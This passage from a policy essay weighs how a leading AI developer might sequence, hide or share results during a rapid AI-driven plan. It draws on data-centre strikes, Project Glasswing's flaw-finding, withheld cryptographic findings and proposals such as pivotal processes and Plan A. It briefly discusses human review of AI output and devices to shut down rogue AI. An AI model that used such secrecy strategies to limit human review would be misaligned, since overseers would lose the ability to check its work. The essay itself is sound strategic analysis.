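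Ukraine's attacks on Russia did more damage to a national AI industry. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the technology company Yandex, one belonging to Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, and one serving the social network VKontakte, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers. The sites hit that month held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

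Ukraine hit the data centres that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, and a Sberbank site that was due to house Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes the attacks as "appearing to target" Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. Neither company has said whether any supercomputers were damaged, and Sberbank said its services were running normally.

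President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 8 October that Ukraine was responding "in kind" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Russian strikes in late September had disrupted internet service for about 100,000 Ukrainian households. The two countries were already attacking each other's refineries, power stations and ports. Ukraine may have welcomed the harm to Russian AI, but neither it nor Iran gave stopping AI progress as its reason.

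Russia was also an unlikely target for the kind of preventive attack MAIM describes. Sberbank estimates that Russian models are up to nine months behind the best American and Chinese ones, while a Russian university puts the gap at three to five years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes will probably have minimal effect on the global AI race, though Russia will struggle to replace its American-designed chips.

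The attacks support the claim that data centres are hard to defend, since these sites are large, can't move and take a long time to rebuild. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of its damaged sites. But most of its customers had resumed work elsewhere by using backups or copying data they could still reach. A leader that kept spare chips and copies of its models in several places might similarly be able to continue its plan after losing a building.

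The evidence about escalation is harder to apply. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine struck AI facilities in Russia, but the two countries had been at war for more than four years by then, and Ukraine had already struck many other targets. A Chinese strike on an American data centre in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

The attacks also give owners an ordinary reason to fortify their data centres, which makes fortification less useful as a red line. Russia's digital ministry has discussed using the military to protect data centres, and an August decree lets the state take over operation of poorly protected facilities. A rival that saw a leader fortify its data centres could no longer be confident that the leader was preparing a bid for dominance.

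Iran has continued to threaten AI projects. In April, one of its generals published satellite images of Stargate, a data centre campus planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) describes a broader threat, made in October, that Iran would act on if the war escalated again. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports that at the end of November, Iran's top security official said AI facilities under construction in the region would be targets if the war resumed.

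Iran's threats resemble MAIM in their targets, but Iran demanded that the United States refrain from military attacks and made no demand about AI research. The threats may still have slowed AI construction. By October, the Emirates were reportedly reviewing the plan for the Stargate campus.

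## Secrecy, the order of steps, and agreements with rivals

A leader that wants to keep its reviews can make its plan harder to exploit by withholding results or carefully choosing which tasks come first. It can also give rivals a reason to leave the plan alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld important results in 2026, which provides some evidence of how long secrecy lasts and what its drawbacks are.

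### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone. Organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would use the model's hacking skills to secure important software. About 50 partners took part at first, and they hoped to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws there that it rated high or critical in severity. Of the 1,752 that people had checked, mostly at outside security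 firms, about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs took much longer. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws of all severities in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them and knew of patches for 629, about 12% of those reported. It doesn't know how many computers run the patched versions.

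The partners' own software probably fared better, because a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using a Claude model already on public sale. But in open-source software, the project's AI found flaws far faster than people could check and repair them, which is the same difficulty that arises in the running example when AI is fast.

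### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Anthropic released one to the public that month, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

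The first rivals appeared slightly earlier than predicted. On 1 September, 21 weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI set the threshold itself, so the announcement doesn't prove that Astra matched Mythos Preview. The company initially limited Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, which appeared at about the same time, was more worrying because anyone could download it. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

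The head start lasted about five months, slightly longer than the 20 weeks of review in the running example. Mozilla had enough time to repair hundreds of flaws in its browser, and those repairs will last, but most of the open-source projects had far too little time. When the head start ended, their unpatched flaws were as exposed as before, and Anthropic now had a long list of them that a spy could try to steal.

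### Proving something without revealing it

Outsiders also had trouble judging the project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since researchers by convention wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch is ready, so that users have time to update.

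Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger with 7,349 entries. Each entry is a hash, a short code calculated from a description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text since making the entry.

The leader in the running example could likewise publish a hash of all ten tasks in week 0 and reveal the text in week 50, to show that it had not changed its aims. This would do little to calm a rival in week 20, though, because the rival could not yet read the plan. A dishonest leader could also publish the hashes of several plans and later reveal whichever looked most innocent. To prevent that, the leader would have to commit publicly to a single hash, and even then rivals would need some way to check that it had no other projects.

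### Weaknesses in encryption

For much of 2026 Anthropic was open about its research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers there found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting people at risk.

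Later discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their strongest models. They aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies also said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

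VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had by then been discussing the matter in secret since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and complete it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, asked the companies to pause. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has held back such work since October, and Google nearly stopped its own in November.

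Rumours of a breakthrough spread anyway. In late November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had set up a group to assess such claims, although there was no public evidence of a practical attack. Secrecy had protected the methods but not the news that something existed. As with the repair of power grid software, that news alone can persuade a rival to start looking. The joint statement also narrowed the search by ruling out the post-quantum standards.

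The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The strongest evidence for her view is that two of the companies found weaknesses independently of each other. Goldwasser has some commercial interest in the question, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

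Still, the secret only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses next summer, those two companies should be safe, but many slower organisations won't be. The new encryption also won't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt later.

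### Fewer people to check the work

When a leader restricts access to a result, fewer people can review it. This matters more when the result is hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The improvement against AES is subtler. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states what it is meant to state.

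The NSA's proposals would make such experts harder to find. The agency is considering whether people in the AI industry should need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and whether it should see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The Jerusalem Post notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a strong government role and said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when".

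Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He points out that officials won't say which encryption is weak, and that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. Without reliable information, people panic, which makes a major upgrade more expensive.

The NSA does have its own experts. VandeHei reports that it already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But the agency also breaks codes, so it may not want everyone to repair a weakness it could use.

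Suppose, for illustration, that a result contains a serious fault, and each expert who reviews it has an independent 20% chance of noticing the fault and a 1% chance of leaking the result. Using five experts instead of 20 cuts the chance of a leak from about 18% to 5%, but it also cuts the chance of catching the fault from about 99% to 67%.

The five could compensate by taking longer. If each extra two weeks gave every expert another independent 20% chance, they would need eight weeks to reach 99%. Ten such reviews would take 80 weeks instead of 20, so the leader would need 60 more weeks of lead. Even this estimate is optimistic, because five people from one company are likely to overlook the same things each time.

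### Hiding the early results

The leader may not have to hide everything, since copying an early result helps a rival most. Suppose the leader in the running example completely hides its first six results, so the seventh is the first that a rival can copy. If the rival steals it in week 33, as soon as the AI finishes, the leader still has four reviews to complete, which take eight weeks. If the result becomes visible only when its review ends in week 35, six weeks of review remain. The rival can therefore exploit at most eight weeks of review, compared with as many as 20 if it steals the first result.

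A rival that needs more than eight weeks to copy the seventh result can't win this way. If copying took 13 weeks, roughly the latest gap for open-weight models, the leader would need to hide only its first four results, even from a thief who didn't wait for the reviews, but if copying took four weeks, hiding six wouldn't be enough.

Results are easiest to hide when the work attracts little attention, so a leader might do all its design and simulation first and postpone anything that involves customers or construction crews. Some steps depend on others, which limits how the leader can order them. It can't test a design in real power stations before the AI has produced it, but it may be free to choose whether to repair power grids or operating systems first.

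Postponing the visible tasks means that repairs protect nobody in the meantime, and the leader doesn't learn how they perform in practice until late in the plan. A mistake in the second task might then affect everything built on it.

Holding back repairs and installing them together can also make the plan more provocative. Suppose each of ten repairs adds three percentage points to the leader's chance of winning a war, but only once it is installed. Installing them one at a time keeps each step well below the 11-point threshold for a preventive attack in Powell's example. If the leader holds back four and installs them together, its chance rises by 12 points. A rival that learned of the delay would have a reason to attack just before the installation.

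### Doing the hard-to-copy steps first

Some tasks make every later one easier. Suppose one of the leader's ten tasks is to start using a large stock of AI chips that the rival can't buy, and these chips cut the AI work in each of the leader's later tasks from three weeks to 1.5. The rival starts 13 weeks late, skips all reviews and finishes in week 43.

| When the leader gains the extra chips | Leader finishes | Rival finishes |
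|---|---|---|
| After the first task | week 36.5 | week 43 |
| After the fifth task | week 42.5 | week 43 |
| After the tenth task | week 50 | week 43 |

The leader wins by more than six weeks without skipping any reviews if the chips come first, but loses by seven weeks if they come last.

This approach conflicts with leaving the visible steps until the end, because things that are hard to copy tend to be large, and everyone can see a new data centre or factory. Even if its purpose is unclear, it gives rivals early notice that the leader is preparing something, and the most time to build their own. A factory could take years to build, so a leader would have to start it well before the rest of a 50-week plan.

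### Steps that can be shared

A leader might also choose tasks whose results it wouldn't mind rivals having, such as software repairs. It can publish these results and have as many people as it likes check them, including outside experts. This avoids most of the drawbacks of secrecy, though a repair still has to stay private for a short time so that attackers can't learn from it.

Shared defences work badly as preparation for a race. Suppose the first five of the ten tasks are repairs that benefit everyone, and the last five lead to something only one side can have. A rival that cares only about winning can skip the repairs and work on the last five tasks while the leader spends 25 weeks on the first five. This objection doesn't apply if the repairs are the whole point of the plan, as they were in Project Glasswing.

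A government may also object to repairing software flaws because its own spies use them. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Soghoian thinks the process is unbalanced. A leader that repairs the world's software gives up some of its ability to break into rivals' computers, which is partly why the repairs reassure those rivals.

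### Many parties instead of one

Critch would go further and let other parties carry out the plan. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses the term "pivotal process" for a large change that several institutions bring about together. In his example of devices that shut down rogue AI, some countries or companies might design the devices, others might build them, and each state would decide whether and how to install them on its own territory.

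Critch prefers this to a single project for two main reasons. The change would happen piecemeal, so a mistake would be less likely to affect the whole world at once. It would also frighten people less, since nobody would be planning to transform the world alone. A company that planned to do that would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders, and he thinks its chief executive would have good reason to fear what those employees might do next. He accepts that coordinating many institutions is difficult and doesn't predict that they will succeed.

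A state that runs part of a sequenced plan doesn't need to copy or sabotage it, but it may not do its part. If ten states must each finish one task, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten finish is 35%. If any eight are enough, the chance of success is 93%. A defence that works when a few countries stay out is therefore much more promising than a ban that a single country can defeat.

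Yudkowsky doubted that Critch's example was as gentle as it sounded, since someone would have to run the devices and monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused, and who would control the forces that carried it out. He argued that plans seem less frightening when they are vague, so nobody could say Critch's was less frightening than his own until Critch filled in the details.

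Another commenter thought that a device that disables electronics with a pulse would in practice be a kind of missile, and asked whether a US system would fire it at a suspected rogue AI in China. Someone else argued that detecting rogue AI is so complicated that the detection system would itself be open to hacking. These objections are strong against automatic devices that use force, but they hardly affect other parts of Critch's example, such as making the internet more secure, which countries can do separately without threatening anyone.

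### Shared gains

Drexler argues that rivals have less reason to interfere if they expect to share in what AI produces. When the total grows many times over, even a modest share can be worth more than everything a state has now, and fighting over the rest would put that share at risk.

The earlier example of preventive war shows how much growth this might take. The rival could expect 54 a year from fighting at once, but at most 37 out of a yearly total of 100 after the leader completed its plan. If the plan also raised the total to 150, a 37% share would be worth 55.5, slightly more than the rival could expect from fighting.

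The required growth depends on how dominant the leader becomes. If the leader's chance of winning a war rose to 95% instead of 70%, the rival could count on only 14.5% of the total, and the total would have to grow nearly fourfold before peace was the better choice. The calculation also assumes that a rival gives up this growth if it fights. A state would still have a motive to attack if it expected to develop equally good AI after the war, or if it cared more about its power relative to the leader than about its income.

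Rivals must also be able to see that they aren't in danger. Drexler recommends "structured transparency", in which a party answers agreed questions about its activities without revealing all the information behind the answers. For instance, inspectors might confirm that a data centre was running only the task its owner had declared, without learning the methods used. In the running example, a rival could use such a system to confirm that people had reviewed each result. The rival could not learn what the leader would order next, but it would discover a change of plan within weeks instead of months.

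Structured transparency would reduce one drawback of secrecy, because the leader could reassure rivals without giving them anything to copy. But it depends on technology and inspectors that both sides trust, and it doesn't force the leader to share its gains. Once dominant, the leader could stop paying rivals and stop answering their questions.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

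Under the plan, AI researchers would share their ideas openly and inspectors would audit the large data centres. The two countries would keep building computing power, but would destroy the new capacity if the deal failed. The plan is also meant to slow progress in algorithms, so that AI improves mainly through additional computing power, which is easier to count.

An agreement like this would remove the rival's main advantage in the running example, skipping the reviews. Suppose the leader publishes each result as soon as its review ends, and the rival copies the first one in four weeks. If the rival must also review its own work, it needs five weeks for each of the other nine tasks and finishes in week 54, four weeks after the leader. It finishes in the same week whichever result it copies. The leader can be completely open and still finish first, as long as inspectors can make sure that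 the rival stops for review.

But the leader would be only four weeks ahead at the end. That may be enough if it only wants to complete a defence, but not if it wants to dominate its rivals. A leader that hopes for a much longer lead, as Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter chip controls, might also refuse to publish its methods, because that would give away much of the lead.

The promise to destroy computing power protects the leader's relative advantage if the deal collapses. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 60, and each adds 400 while the deal lasts. If the deal then collapses, they can race with 500 and 460. The American advantage has shrunk from 67% to 9%, and both sides can move much faster than before. Destroying the new chips would restore the original balance.

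But both sides have to destroy their new chips. If only the United States did, it would have 100 units against China's 460. Each government would therefore want the other to start first, just after they had stopped trusting each other. One way round this would be to let each country disable the other's new data centres, as in MAIM but with prior consent. Either government might find that hard to accept, and the owners of the chips would lose an enormous investment.

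### Objections to open research

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong disagreed most about openness. One feared that researchers would discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and that auditing large data centres could then no longer contain it. He proposed instead that American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories but share what they learn only with people who have security clearances.

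Another commenter objected that, under that arrangement, if someone discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it and each could secretly run superintelligent systems. The deal would then hold only if both governments feared losing control of AI enough not to use the method even when they could do so unnoticed. The first commenter agreed that this would still be very dangerous, but thought that keeping the method from everyone else would at least gain some time.

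The discussion also raised the concern that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe, because researchers could not speak freely. Secret research on encryption loses reviewers in the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

One reader was more worried by the growth in computing power. If both countries held back new algorithms while they built more data centres, an unexpected discovery would have a greater effect because there would be more chips to run it on. Someone else preferred to restrict chips and let research continue, and guessed that this alone might often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. But a rival that lags in chips could see a freeze on them as an attempt to make its weakness permanent.

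### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk but are nowhere near such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America,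 2026) notes that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement.

A promise to keep people involved would suit a leader that reviews every task anyway. But neither government has announced a way to check the promise, and in the same month the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The incident channel is more modest but could help sooner. If a bounded task went wrong and damaged something in China, American officials could use the channel to explain what happened before the Chinese government concluded it was under attack.
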